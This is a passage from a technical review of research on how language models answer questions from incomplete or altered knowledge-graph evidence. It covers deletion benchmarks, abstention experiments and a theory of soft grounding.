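- **Hits@Hard** is the share for which its answers include the hard one.
- The **Hard Hits Rate** is Hits@Hard divided by Hits@Any.

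If the family graph lists four brothers for a person and the experimenters delete one, a system that names only the other three scores a hit under Hits@Any but a miss under Hits@Hard. A system that could infer the deleted facts from the remaining ones would have about the same Hard Hits Rate on the complete and incomplete graphs.

None of the six systems that Zhou and colleagues compared came close to that. They tested Generate-on-Graph separately, and its results show that Hits@Any, the easier score, can hide a large decline. On the family graph, Hits@Any barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.58, while the Hard Hits Rate fell from 0.96 to 0.28. Multiplying the two gives Hits@Hard, which fell from about 0.58 to 0.16. On FB15k-237 both scores dropped, Hits@Any from 0.46 to 0.20 and the Hard Hits Rate from 0.57 to 0.23. Zhou and colleagues explain that the system tends to fill gaps from the model's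 memorized knowledge, which includes nothing about an entity labeled "entity 39".

### Drops by method, and what names add

The size of the drop depends mostly on training. El Khatib and Difallah reprint the other systems' F1 scores on Wikidata5m, this time with readable names. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong answers. StructGPT, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, which had no training on the task, each lost about half of their scores, with StructGPT falling from 0.81 to 0.40. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) and GNN-RAG, which were trained on BRINK's training questions, started just below 0.8 and stayed above 0.6. The score of a third trained system, G-Retriever, hardly changed, but it was only 0.32 to begin with.

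Training on the benchmark's questions gives a system practice with the same kinds of rule, so the smaller drop needn't mean better reasoning in general. On FB15k-237, Plan-on-Graph did better than RoG with symmetric rules, the simplest kind, in which a relation such as "spouse" holds in both directions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that RoG overfitted to patterns in its training data. The untrained systems ran on GPT-3.5 and RoG on Llama 2, so newer models may well do better.

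In about 70% of failures, the system's search had not retrieved any path that could lead to the right answer. For example, one system was asked for the source of a figure on mortgages in New York City and should have reasoned from the source for Manhattan. Instead, it retrieved a path from the city through a node called "Phone Number" to Pace University, and answered "Pace University".

Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the entities: random numbers, Freebase's own codes and ordinary names. Every model did better with names, on both the full graphs and the graphs with facts removed, while Freebase's codes were hardly better than random numbers. They conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised facts.

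Memory is surely part of the reason, but names also show what kind of thing an entity is. A model can tell from the name "Pace University", but not from the number "4821", that the entity is an unlikely source for mortgage figures, even if it has never seen the right answer. The gain on the full graphs, which contain the answer, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits memory. Comparing names with numbers therefore measures the total benefit of names, only part of which comes from recalled facts. Made-up but realistic names would separate the two effects better.

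### Rules that often fail

"Logically inferable" is too strong a description of the facts deleted for the BRINK reasoning benchmark, though Zhou and colleagues use it, because the minimum confidence for a rule was only 0.3. A rule can enter the benchmark even if the graph lacks its conclusion in 70% of the cases where its premises hold. Some of those missing conclusions will be true, since the graph was incomplete before any facts were deleted. AMIE3 partly allows for this with a second measure, which ignores a failed prediction if the graph has no triple of that kind for the entity. The minimum on that measure was 0.4, so rules that fail more often than they succeed can still enter the benchmark.

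In the printed example from the family graph, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is an uncle of person 14. Under the rule, person 205 is therefore a brother of person 139. But person 205 could also be the mother's brother or, if the graph counts uncles by marriage, an aunt's husband. The premises make the conclusion likely but not certain, as with inferring German nationality from birth in Ulm.

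Other examples have the same weakness. One rule infers that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film's country is the United States, which contains New York, whose economic output the graph records in dollars. Another puts the Lumia 610 phone in the same product series as the Lumia 620 because one model follows the other. Both conclusions are true according to the full graph, but they could be false even if the premises were true.

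Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. They say that lower thresholds let in unreliable rules, while higher ones left too many questions about the same few relations. They also checked that the questions were answerable by giving models both the premises and the rule. GPT-3.5 then answered 84% to 88% correctly and GPT-4o 90% to 94%. This is good evidence that a model can apply a rule it is given, but it doesn't test whether the rule is sound. In the actual test, the model also has to come up with the rule itself.

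The choice of questions also favors models that guess. Every question comes from a case where the rule's conclusion was in the full graph, so a model that treats every uncle as the father's brother will find the hard answer. No question was built from a case where the rule gave a false conclusion. F1 penalizes some of this guessing, because listing a maternal uncle among the brothers lowers precision, but Hits@Hard and the Hard Hits Rate don't penalize it at all. A system that names only the brothers listed in the damaged graph would have a Hard Hits Rate of zero, even though the graph supported all of its answers.

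A high score on BRINK may therefore reflect sound deduction, good judgement about what is probable, or both. Testing only relations that really hold in both directions, such as "spouse", would measure deduction more cleanly, but only 27 of the 1,066 rules for FB15k-237 are symmetric, and the family graph has none.

### Which evidence is missing

A single average also hides the fact that some triples matter much more than others. *MissDiag* keeps the question and its answer fixed and changes only which part of the evidence is missing. It starts from a small graph of relevant triples and removes up to 30% of them in one of four ways:

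- at random;
- from around the entities named in the question, sparing any triple that touches an answer;
- by relation, taking out the most common relations first;
- from around the answer, starting with the triples that contain it.

Thirteen systems answered the same 1,050 questions. Removing triples around the answer hurt every system the most, lowering F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points on a 100-point scale. Removing triples around the question often made little difference and sometimes helped. NSM, an older trained model, gained 24.1 points, presumably because it had less irrelevant material to sort through.

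Generate-on-Graph was designed for incomplete graphs, but it lost 19.8 points when the triples around the answer were removed, while Think-on-Graph lost 11.4. The two systems scored similarly on the complete evidence, at 81.7 and 79.5. Generate-on-Graph's ability to write missing triples evidently didn't prevent the larger drop in this test, though both systems used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that may not have learned many of the facts.

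Strict marking can record a loss when a system gives the same answer in different words, so the researchers also tried accepting any answer with the same meaning. The losses for four language models reading the triples directly then changed by about one point at most, and removing facts around the answer still did the most harm. The effect was also stronger where the evidence offered fewer alternatives, averaging 26.7 points across those four models on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest.

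*MissDiag* still measures what it calls the system's response as a change in score. For instance, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 90.0 to 73.0 when triples around the answer were removed. Some of the remaining 73 points must come from the surviving triples, because the removal stops at 30%, and some may come from the model's memory. The main comparison cannot separate these two sources because it includes no run without a graph.

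### Changing the answer instead of deleting it

It is easier to detect when a model is answering from memory if the graph contains a different answer from the one the model learned. In *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Dell'Oro takes 1,462 questions from WebQuestionsSP and replaces the correct answers with false ones everywhere in the accompanying graph. If the model still gives the real answer, that answer almost certainly comes from memory.

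The graph was altered at four levels. In the first three, a language model wrote slightly different, significantly different or comical replacements for people and places, and years moved by 3, 30 or 100. In the fourth, a meaningless eight-character string replaced each name. GPT-4.1-nano answered questions using two KG-RAG systems, RoG and Graph Constrained Reasoning, which can only produce paths that exist in the graph. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the altered graph, the real answer or neither.

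| Change to the answer | Graph Constrained Reasoning: altered / real / neither | RoG: altered / real / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64 / 10 / 26 | 50 / 21 / 30 |
| Significant | 52 / 11 / 37 | 39 / 20 / 41 |
| Comical | 63 / 10 / 27 | 42 / 25 / 33 |
| Meaningless string | 24 / 21 / 55 | 7 / 35 / 58 |

With the unaltered graph, RoG had given the expected answer 80% of the time. Poor searching can't explain the fall to 7%, because RoG plans its paths from relations alone, and it found a correct path for 87% of questions in every version of the graph. Dell'Oro notes that the model was instructed to go by the information provided. It often gave the real answer anyway, even with the altered triple in its prompt. Among questions that the model could also answer without a graph, and for which RoG had found a correct path, it gave the real answer 50% of the time and the meaningless string 8%.

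Some of this behavior is reasonable, since a person who read that somebody's wife was "a3f09c1e" would also suspect the data. These experiments test conflict between the graph and memory, and a model that overrides a strange triple might behave differently when the triple is absent. But they show that a model given a complete path can still answer from memory and leave no sign of having done so. On an unaltered graph, the same answer would look fully supported.

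Dell'Oro also measured the opposite problem, in which the model ignores a correct graph. When the model was wrong without the graph and the graph then gave it the right answer, it stayed wrong in 11% to 24% of cases, depending on the system and model. The true figure may be lower, because Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong in the test without a graph and found that 44 were acceptable. For example, the model said Jamaicans speak "Patois (Jamaican Creole)", while the answer key had "Jamaican Creole English Language". The tests with the full-size GPT-4.1 covered only 86 questions, so differences between the two models are uncertain.

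In most of the thesis's tests, 60% to 86% of the errors occurred even though a correct path was available, whereas the failures in BRINK came mainly from the search. These results are compatible because the tests differ. The thesis leaves a direct path to the altered answer in the graph, so the answer is easy to find but implausible. BRINK removes the direct link, so the system has to look for an indirect path.

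### Longer answers and damaged graphs

In all of these tests, the answer is a name, a date or a short list. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) built OKGQA, a benchmark of questions that take a paragraph to answer, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. The evidence comes from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. A language model breaks each answer into single statements, and the answer's FActScore is the percentage of them that Wikipedia supports.

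GPT-4o scored 55.3 with no outside evidence, and 54.3 when asked to reason step by step without evidence. Retrieved Wikipedia text raised its score to 69.5. It scored higher with evidence from the graph, reaching 72.5 with separate triples, 75.6 with connected paths, and 75.3 with a whole connected portion of the graph (a subgraph). Smaller models improved by similar amounts with graph evidence.

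Sui and colleagues then damaged the graph in four ways: deleting triples, connecting them to the wrong entities, swapping relations between triples, and replacing relations with similar but incorrect ones. With moderate damage, answers were still more accurate than those from chain-of-thought prompting without a graph. Once half of the triples were damaged, answers based on separate triples or paths fell below that baseline. When relations were replaced, the advantage over the baseline disappeared at around 40%. Answers based on subgraphs were the least affected by damage. Sui and colleagues argue that a maintained graph such as Wikidata is unlikely to be nearly that damaged.

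This is good news for the accuracy of KG-RAG. A damaged graph sometimes gave almost no benefit on ComplexWebQuestions, but the task there is different. A model usually fails a two-hop question if either link is missing, whereas a paragraph contains many statements, and a surviving triple can improve one of them even if the triple next to it is gone. DBpedia also takes much of its content from Wikipedia, so the evidence and the marking partly share a source, which probably adds to the gain.

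FActScore does not compare the answer with the retrieved triples. If half of the triples about Nixon are missing and the model fills in the missing facts correctly from memory, FActScore counts those statements as correct. Sui and colleagues found that graph evidence makes answers more accurate. Measuring whether it also leads the model to add fewer unsupported links would require checking the same statements against the triples.

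## Experiments on whether models hold back when evidence runs out

Most deletion experiments score both an abstention and a wrong guess as zero. Other experiments give a model evidence that doesn't settle the question and count abstention as correct, but most of these use text passages rather than triples. Their findings about instructions, and about evidence that comes close to an answer, should still apply to KG-RAG, because the model has to judge whether its prompt yields an answer in either case. The percentages may not transfer, because passages include qualifications and background that triples leave out. A few studies have tested abstention on triples.

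### Sorting questions by whether the context suffices

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, either the search missed something or the model misused what the search returned. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these two causes for models that have long been superseded, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Applying this label doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a context that states a wrong answer still counts as sufficient. An outdated triple naming John Harbaugh as the Ravens' coach would therefore be sufficient for the coach question, while the ownership triples alone would not.

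In one example from Joren and colleagues, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. This standard is a little looser than entailment. If the context says that Ali lives in Paris and took a train from Paris to Marseille, Joren and colleagues accept that Ali lives in France, since no train runs to Marseille from Paris, Texas. The context doesn't entail this, because someone who lives in Paris, Texas, could take that train while visiting France.

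People labelled 115 question-context pairs by this definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of their labels, so the researchers used it to label three larger question sets. On Musique, a multi-hop set, it labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, even though the questions came from the subset meant to be answerable.

When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o but also gave fewer correct answers. Wrong answers usually outnumbered abstentions even when the context was sufficient, so better searching would not have removed all the errors.

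Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, because a passage that contains the answer should turn an abstention into an answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may also make a model more confident. Gemini's 100% probably reflects how it reacted to a prompt without documents more than what it knew.

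The models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to memory, but they also found lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and answers that combined the context with a missing link. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, the title is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Joren and colleagues count this gap-filling as a success because their ideal system combines the context with parametric knowledge.

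### Deciding when to answer

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would throw away all of those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence:

1. The model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Open models do this by sampling 20 answers and then judging five times whether the answer is right, and proprietary models state a probability in a single reply.
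2. A smaller model, FLAMe, reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text) and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is.
3. A logistic regression turns the two signals into a predicted probability that the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains if that probability is above a threshold chosen by the developer.

The regression predicts 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c + w₂s)), where *c* is confidence and *s* is a sufficiency label of 0 or 1. It learns *b*, *w₁* and *w₂* from examples. A stricter threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and should raise the share of answers that are correct.

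On HotpotQA, adding the sufficient-context label to confidence improved accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5% for Gemini at around 70% coverage. On Musique with Gemma, the label didn't help, and the regression set its weight, *w₂*, to zero. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy on that set, 18.4% overall. Splitting the context into chunks for FLAMe may also have contributed. If the two links of a two-hop chain are in different chunks, neither chunk is sufficient alone, so FLAMe labels the context insufficient even though it contains the whole chain.

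They also fine-tuned models on examples whose answer was "I don't know". These models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

### One added sentence

A KG-RAG system often retrieves only part of what a question needs, and a single label for the whole context doesn't show how the model handles each part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a pilot study published in November, scored the parts separately. Each question has three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the applicant needs and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material covers one, two or all three.

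The experiment used six versions of the material for each of five scenarios, making 30 cases. Across these cases, the material covered 50 parts and left 40 uncovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times under each prompt, so each model gave 150 responses per prompt. Some of the material makes an unsupported conclusion easy to draw. In a case about the UK's immigration health surcharge, the material states that the visa holder pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care, but not what the payment buys. A model could easily conclude from this that care is free for the whole family.

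The basic prompt told the model only that it was an advisory assistant and that this was its reference material. A second version added a sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover a part. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every part of every response, including its own responses, and Mohammadi repeated the scoring with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how often the models made unsupported claims.

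| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts: Haiku / Sonnet as judge | Covered parts: Haiku / Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | 71% / 85% | 25% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 90% / 93% | 26% / 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, added sentence | 0% / 2% | 2% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, added sentence | 6% / 9% | 8% / 19% |

A one-sentence instruction therefore removed nearly all the gap-filling on uncovered parts. Claude Haiku did no worse on the covered parts, but Llama withheld an answer on 7% of them, up from 1%. Mohammadi concludes that the basic rates reflect how models behave without instructions on using the material, rather than an inability to hold back. Many KG-RAG prompts even invite the model to add its own knowledge.

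The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations of the source material. Given the statement that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered "No" when asked whether bots were allowed. Given "most programmes require 6.5", a model reported 6.5 as the required score. Reading two border triples as a complete list of Bolivia's neighbours is a similar error.

The judges were also least reliable at catching these errors. In a blind check of 30 parts from responses to the longer prompt, Mohammadi's own labels matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22, and most of the disagreements concerned claims added to covered parts. Telling an answer from a non-answer was much easier, so the figures for uncovered parts are more reliable. Still, one person wrote all the cases and did all the labelling, and the intervals are wide. For example, the interval around Claude Haiku's 71% runs from 55% to 86%.

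The rates also depend on what counts as holding back. Mohammadi treats "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of unanswerable questions, defines abstention to include expressing uncertainty or caveats, so the same reply could count as abstention under its definition.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Mohammadi notes that an earlier study also found that an instruction to abstain works well when evidence is missing. That study, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, appeared in August and tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from each of two sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages in several versions:

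- all five passages support the answer;
- three support it, and the search ranked the other two highly although they lack the answer;
- all five are highly ranked passages that lack the answer;
- four lack the answer, and one is a supporting passage in which a false answer replaces the true one.

The models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but an average of 41.6% when a misleading passage was present, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Asking them to first reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

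In 63% of the answers given under the abstention instruction, the model repeated the planted falsehood, which the passage stated. These answers are false but supported, like "Harbaugh" taken from an old triple, so most of this failure is not gap-filling. The model was told to judge whether there was enough evidence, and by that test it was right to answer. Setiawan also distinguishes checking whether context is sufficient from checking whether it is correct. Only 3% of the answers were correct. The remaining third or so matched neither the true nor the planted answer, and some of those were probably gap-filling.

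Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both studies, with very different results. It answered under 4% of questions with missing evidence in Setiawan's study, even when the prompt said nothing about abstaining, but made unsupported claims on 90% of the parts that the evidence didn't cover in Mohammadi's. However, Setiawan's basic prompt already restricted the model to the passages, and the model had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain" in every reply. That field may matter as much as the prompt's wording, because it forces the model to decide each time whether to answer.

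### Evidence on the right subject

Passages that were merely on topic easily misled earlier models. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) fine-tuned the language model T5-XL partly on questions paired with random passages, for which the correct output was "unanswerable". The model then abstained on 98.0% of new questions with random passages, but on only 1.1% when ChatGPT had written passages that discussed the question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey, the passage praised the performance without naming the actor.

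The model had probably learned to check whether the passage was on topic, since every off-topic passage in its training data meant "unanswerable". Adding unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data, where the passage is relevant but lacks the answer, raised abstention on related passages to 99.9%. The weakness therefore came from the training examples, not from a limit of the model. Setiawan's missing-evidence passages were also on topic, and newer models given a clear instruction abstained on nearly all of those questions.

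Partial triples resemble related passages because a graph search starts from the topic entity, so its results are on topic even when a link is missing. The ownership triples, for example, name Steve Bisciotti and the Baltimore Ravens and lack only the coach. A system that abstains when evidence looks off-topic would not abstain on these triples.

Setiawan's misleading version of HotpotQA comes close to this situation. Each question has two supporting passages, but this version keeps only one, with a false answer written into it. Setiawan thinks the models abstained more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions because the false answer clashes with the rest of the chain, but the missing passage could also explain the difference. Even so, instructed models answered 14% to 28% of these questions, compared with under 1% when both supporting passages were missing. The false answer must account for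 part of that increase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a partial chain.

### Abstention on triples

The most direct results on triples come from *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a study of detecting wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout received a set of retrieved triples for each question and had to pick its answers from the entities in them or reply "unknown". The table gives the percentage of test questions on which it replied "unknown". PUGG is a set of Polish questions based on Wikidata.

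| Question set | Right answer absent from the triples | Right answer present |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 39.1% | 3.6% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| PUGG | 39.6% | 1.0% |

The model clearly responded to missing evidence, but it still answered too often. The search often failed to return a right answer (60.1% of the time on ComplexWebQuestions). Overall, the model gave answers that could not be right to about 23% of all WebQuestionsSP questions, 27% of ComplexWebQuestions questions and 32% of PUGG questions. These figures are the share of questions without a right answer in the triples multiplied by the share of those that the model answered anyway.

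The model could choose only entities in the triples, so it could not supply a name from memory, which is what happened in the Harbaugh answer. Its errors are all retrieved entities put in the wrong role. The right-hand column is also an imperfect measure of excessive caution, because an entity can appear in the triples without the link that makes it the answer.

*Simple Is Effective* includes a similar comparison in which the model could write any answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 29% of the ComplexWebQuestions questions whose answers were missing from the graph and 7% of the others. On WebQuestionsSP the figures were 19% and 2%, but that dataset had only 69 questions with missing answers. GPT-4o-mini refused fewer of the questions with missing answers, 20% on ComplexWebQuestions and 10% on WebQuestionsSP. RoG, which uses a fine-tuned model, never refused.

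The models also gave different kinds of wrong answers. On the ComplexWebQuestions questions without answers in the graph, 70% of the answers from one version of RoG were wrong names that appeared nowhere in its triples. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose prompt demonstrated reasoning from triples, only 11% were wrong names from outside the triples, while 78% were wrong names taken from them. The prompt and the lack of fine-tuning may both have kept Llama closer to the evidence, but a retrieved name can still be an unsupported answer. A check that only looked for the answer's name among the triples would miss most of Llama's errors.

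Another experiment in the same paper gives a minimum rate of answering from memory. The researchers replaced the retrieved triples with random ones and removed any that contained a right answer. Although the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to answer from the triples, it still gave at least one right answer to 49.6% of WebQuestionsSP questions. It therefore abstained on at most about half of the questions, and on fewer if it also guessed wrong on some. With no triples, it answered 71.0% correctly, so the random triples stopped or misled it on some questions it could have answered from memory.

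Prompt wording also affects how often models decline to answer when the evidence comes from a graph. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphRAG, in which a language model first builds a small graph from retrieved documents. When the documents were irrelevant to the question, GPT-4o-mini declined 12.66% of the time with GraphRAG's default prompt and 42.66% with a prompt that confined it to the documents and told it to refuse if they were insufficient. GPT-3.5 declined 33% of the time with the stricter prompt. Both models are old, but the results show that an explicit instruction does not always work as well as it did in Mohammadi's pilot.

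*HopRefusalBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, varies where in a chain of steps the problem lies. It starts from a single unanswerable question and uses a knowledge graph to add steps before or after it. The original question may ask for something nobody knows, contain a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. A search agent has to notice this defect partway through otherwise ordinary steps. This differs from noticing that a search came back incomplete, because more searching would not repair the question.

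### How readily current models guess

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The best available figures for those models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test provides no retrieved evidence and measures how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting for how long the model reasons. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

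General progress has evidently not made guessing rare, though the low Gemini rates show that it isn't inevitable. Guessing may persist partly because common scoring methods reward it. The figures leave out correct answers, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. They also measure how readily models answer from memory alone, so they can't show whether a model that guesses freely without documents would still obey an instruction to stay within a set of triples.

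### The price of caution

Any method that makes a model abstain more can also make it withhold answers that the evidence supports. In Setiawan's experiments, when models had full supporting evidence, telling them to abstain when necessary cut the share of questions they answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. About 46% of the lost answers had been correct. A stricter check also asked each model the question without passages and abstained if a confident answer from memory disagreed. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the check also abstained on half of the questions that the same model had answered correctly from good evidence.

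*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on GPT-5.1, which is newer than most models in these studies but well behind the current ones. The model should always abstain on FaithEval, whose contexts are unanswerable or misleading. On the question-answering benchmarks HotpotQA and MIRAGE, an abstention counts as unnecessary. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model abstained.

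| Method | FaithEval | HotpotQA | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Check for sufficient context | 70.7% | 14.3% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The check for sufficient context, based on Joren and colleagues' work, caught most of the bad contexts but withheld nearly half of the answers on MIRAGE. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, only some of which lack enough evidence, the prompt encouraging abstention raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate from 32.1% to 84.3%, while its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 40.0%.

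Twin Worlds, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, replaces the names in the question and evidence with invented ones and queries the model again. If the answer comes from the evidence, it should change along with the names. Suppose the system renames Bisciotti and the Ravens in the coach question. A model that took the coach's name from the evidence would return the invented name that replaced it, which the system could translate back, whereas a model that produced "Harbaugh" from its training would no longer have the real names to prompt that answer. The system makes three renamed copies, translates the three answers back, and answers only if the share that match the original is at least 0.6, which requires two of the three.

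This appears to have almost no drawbacks on FaithEval, HotpotQA and MIRAGE, but each of those sets consists almost entirely of questions that call for the same decision. On FEVER, where the system has to distinguish between questions that call for different decisions, accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 65.5%. Renaming is also better suited to catching remembered facts than typical associations, since a model can add such associations to invented names too, as one did in Axelsson and Skantze's study.

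## What theory says about inference from incomplete evidence

Most of the methods that made models abstain more often also made them withhold correct answers. Better judgement could recover those answers where the evidence was good, but Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that some loss is unavoidable when an answer goes beyond the evidence.

### Two worlds with the same triples

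The proof requires two possible worlds that produce the same triples, as in the coach question. A search from Steve Bisciotti could return identical ownership triples in 2024 and in late 2026, but "John Harbaugh coaches the Ravens" was true in 2024 and is false now.

A hard rule keeps or rejects a proposed statement based only on the question, the triples and the statement itself. These inputs are the same in both years, so the decision must be too. But the statement is true in 2024 and false in 2026, so either decision is wrong in one of those years. Therefore, no hard rule based on the graph alone can reject every false addition and keep every true one.

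Deciding at random whether to keep the statement doesn't help. A rule that keeps it with probability *r* is right with probability *r* in 2024 and 1 − *r* in 2026, and these add up to 1 whatever the value of *r*. Cleverer processing of the triples doesn't help either, because the triples are identical in both years.

Database researchers have long used a similar distinction. The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) describes certain answers, which hold in every possible completion of an incomplete database, and possible answers, which hold in at least one. Minter and Harbaugh are both possible answers to the coach question, but neither is certain, and a model that fills the gap asserts one of them anyway.

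The theorem gives no error rate and doesn't imply that gap-filling is inevitable. A system that replies "not stated" whenever a link is missing never asserts an unsupported link, though it misses every answer that is true but unrecorded.

Outside information can also settle the answer when the evidence fits more than one. A second search might return the coach triple, or the model's memory might help, since its training text comes from the real world. But if the training data ends in 2025, the model has the same memory before and after the Ravens changed coaches, so that memory can't be used to tell which coach is current.

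Li and Song accept hard rules where someone guarantees that the relevant part of the graph is complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys formal ways to record such guarantees. With this guarantee, a hard rule removes only wrong answers, so the right ones become more probable. Constrained decoding, which lets a model write only paths that exist in the graph, applies a hard rule with or without this guarantee.

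### Lowering a probability instead of deleting a name

Li and Song's alternative, soft grounding, makes unsupported answers less likely without ruling them out. Each candidate answer starts with the probability *p* that the model gives it. It also receives an energy *E*, a number that is low when the triples support the answer and higher when they don't. The new probability is

*p* × exp(−λ*E*), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the candidates.

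The number λ sets how much weight the evidence gets, and at λ = 0 the model's probabilities don't change. Li and Song derive the formula by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the model's own, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The second is λ times the average energy. The new probabilities therefore stay as close to the model's own as the chosen weight on the evidence allows.

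Suppose that, for the coach question in late 2026, a model gives Minter a probability of 0.6, Harbaugh 0.3 and "not stated" 0.1. The ownership triples support neither name, so each name has an energy of 1. "Not stated" describes the triples correctly, so it has an energy of 0. At λ = 2, multiplying the probability of each name by exp(−2), about 0.135, gives weights of 0.081 for Minter and 0.041 for Harbaugh, while "not stated" stays at 0.1. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.222, gives the third row of the table.

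| λ | Minter | Harbaugh | "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| infinite (the limit) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is hard filtering. As λ grows without limit, both names drop to zero and only the reply that fits the evidence remains.

At every finite λ, Minter stays twice as likely as Harbaugh, because the graph contains nothing to distinguish them and the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same penalty factor. A model trained before January 2026 might start with the probabilities reversed, and Harbaugh would then keep the 2:1 lead. Soft grounding can't distinguish the two names any better than a hard rule can, but it keeps both available for a further search or check. Li and Song stress that keeping a name available doesn't mean endorsing it.

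The formula only makes the system less likely to name Minter as the coach. The ownership triples give no reason to doubt that he is, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.37 as the chance that he is the coach.

Other triples could favor one name over the other. Suppose the search also returns (New York Giants, head coach, John Harbaugh), and the developer assumes that nobody coaches two teams at once. Li and Song want contradicted answers to have higher energy than merely unsupported ones, so Harbaugh's energy might rise to 2. At λ = 2, the probabilities become about 0.43 for Minter, 0.03 for Harbaugh and 0.54 for "not stated", and the odds of Minter over Harbaugh rise from 2:1 to about 15:1.

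If the search finds the missing coach triple, Minter's energy falls to 0, but λ must still be large enough to overcome the model's own preference. A model that favours Harbaugh 2:1 needs a λ above 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one that favours him 90:1 needs a λ above 4.5. With a large λ, however, the system follows outdated or wrongly matched triples as readily as correct ones. Under Li and Song's bound, a fault in the evidence that shifts the candidates' energies relative to one another by at most 0.1 can change any answer's probability by no more than about 10 percentage points at λ = 2 and 46 points at λ = 10.

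Soft grounding can select the right name only if it is among the model's candidates, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A model trained before Minter's appointment may never propose him. The developer also has to choose λ, decide how to measure energy, and keep the energy of unsupported answers finite, since infinite energy would turn the method back into a hard filter. Li and Song present a theory without experiments and don't claim that soft grounding makes answers more accurate.

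### When a guess pays

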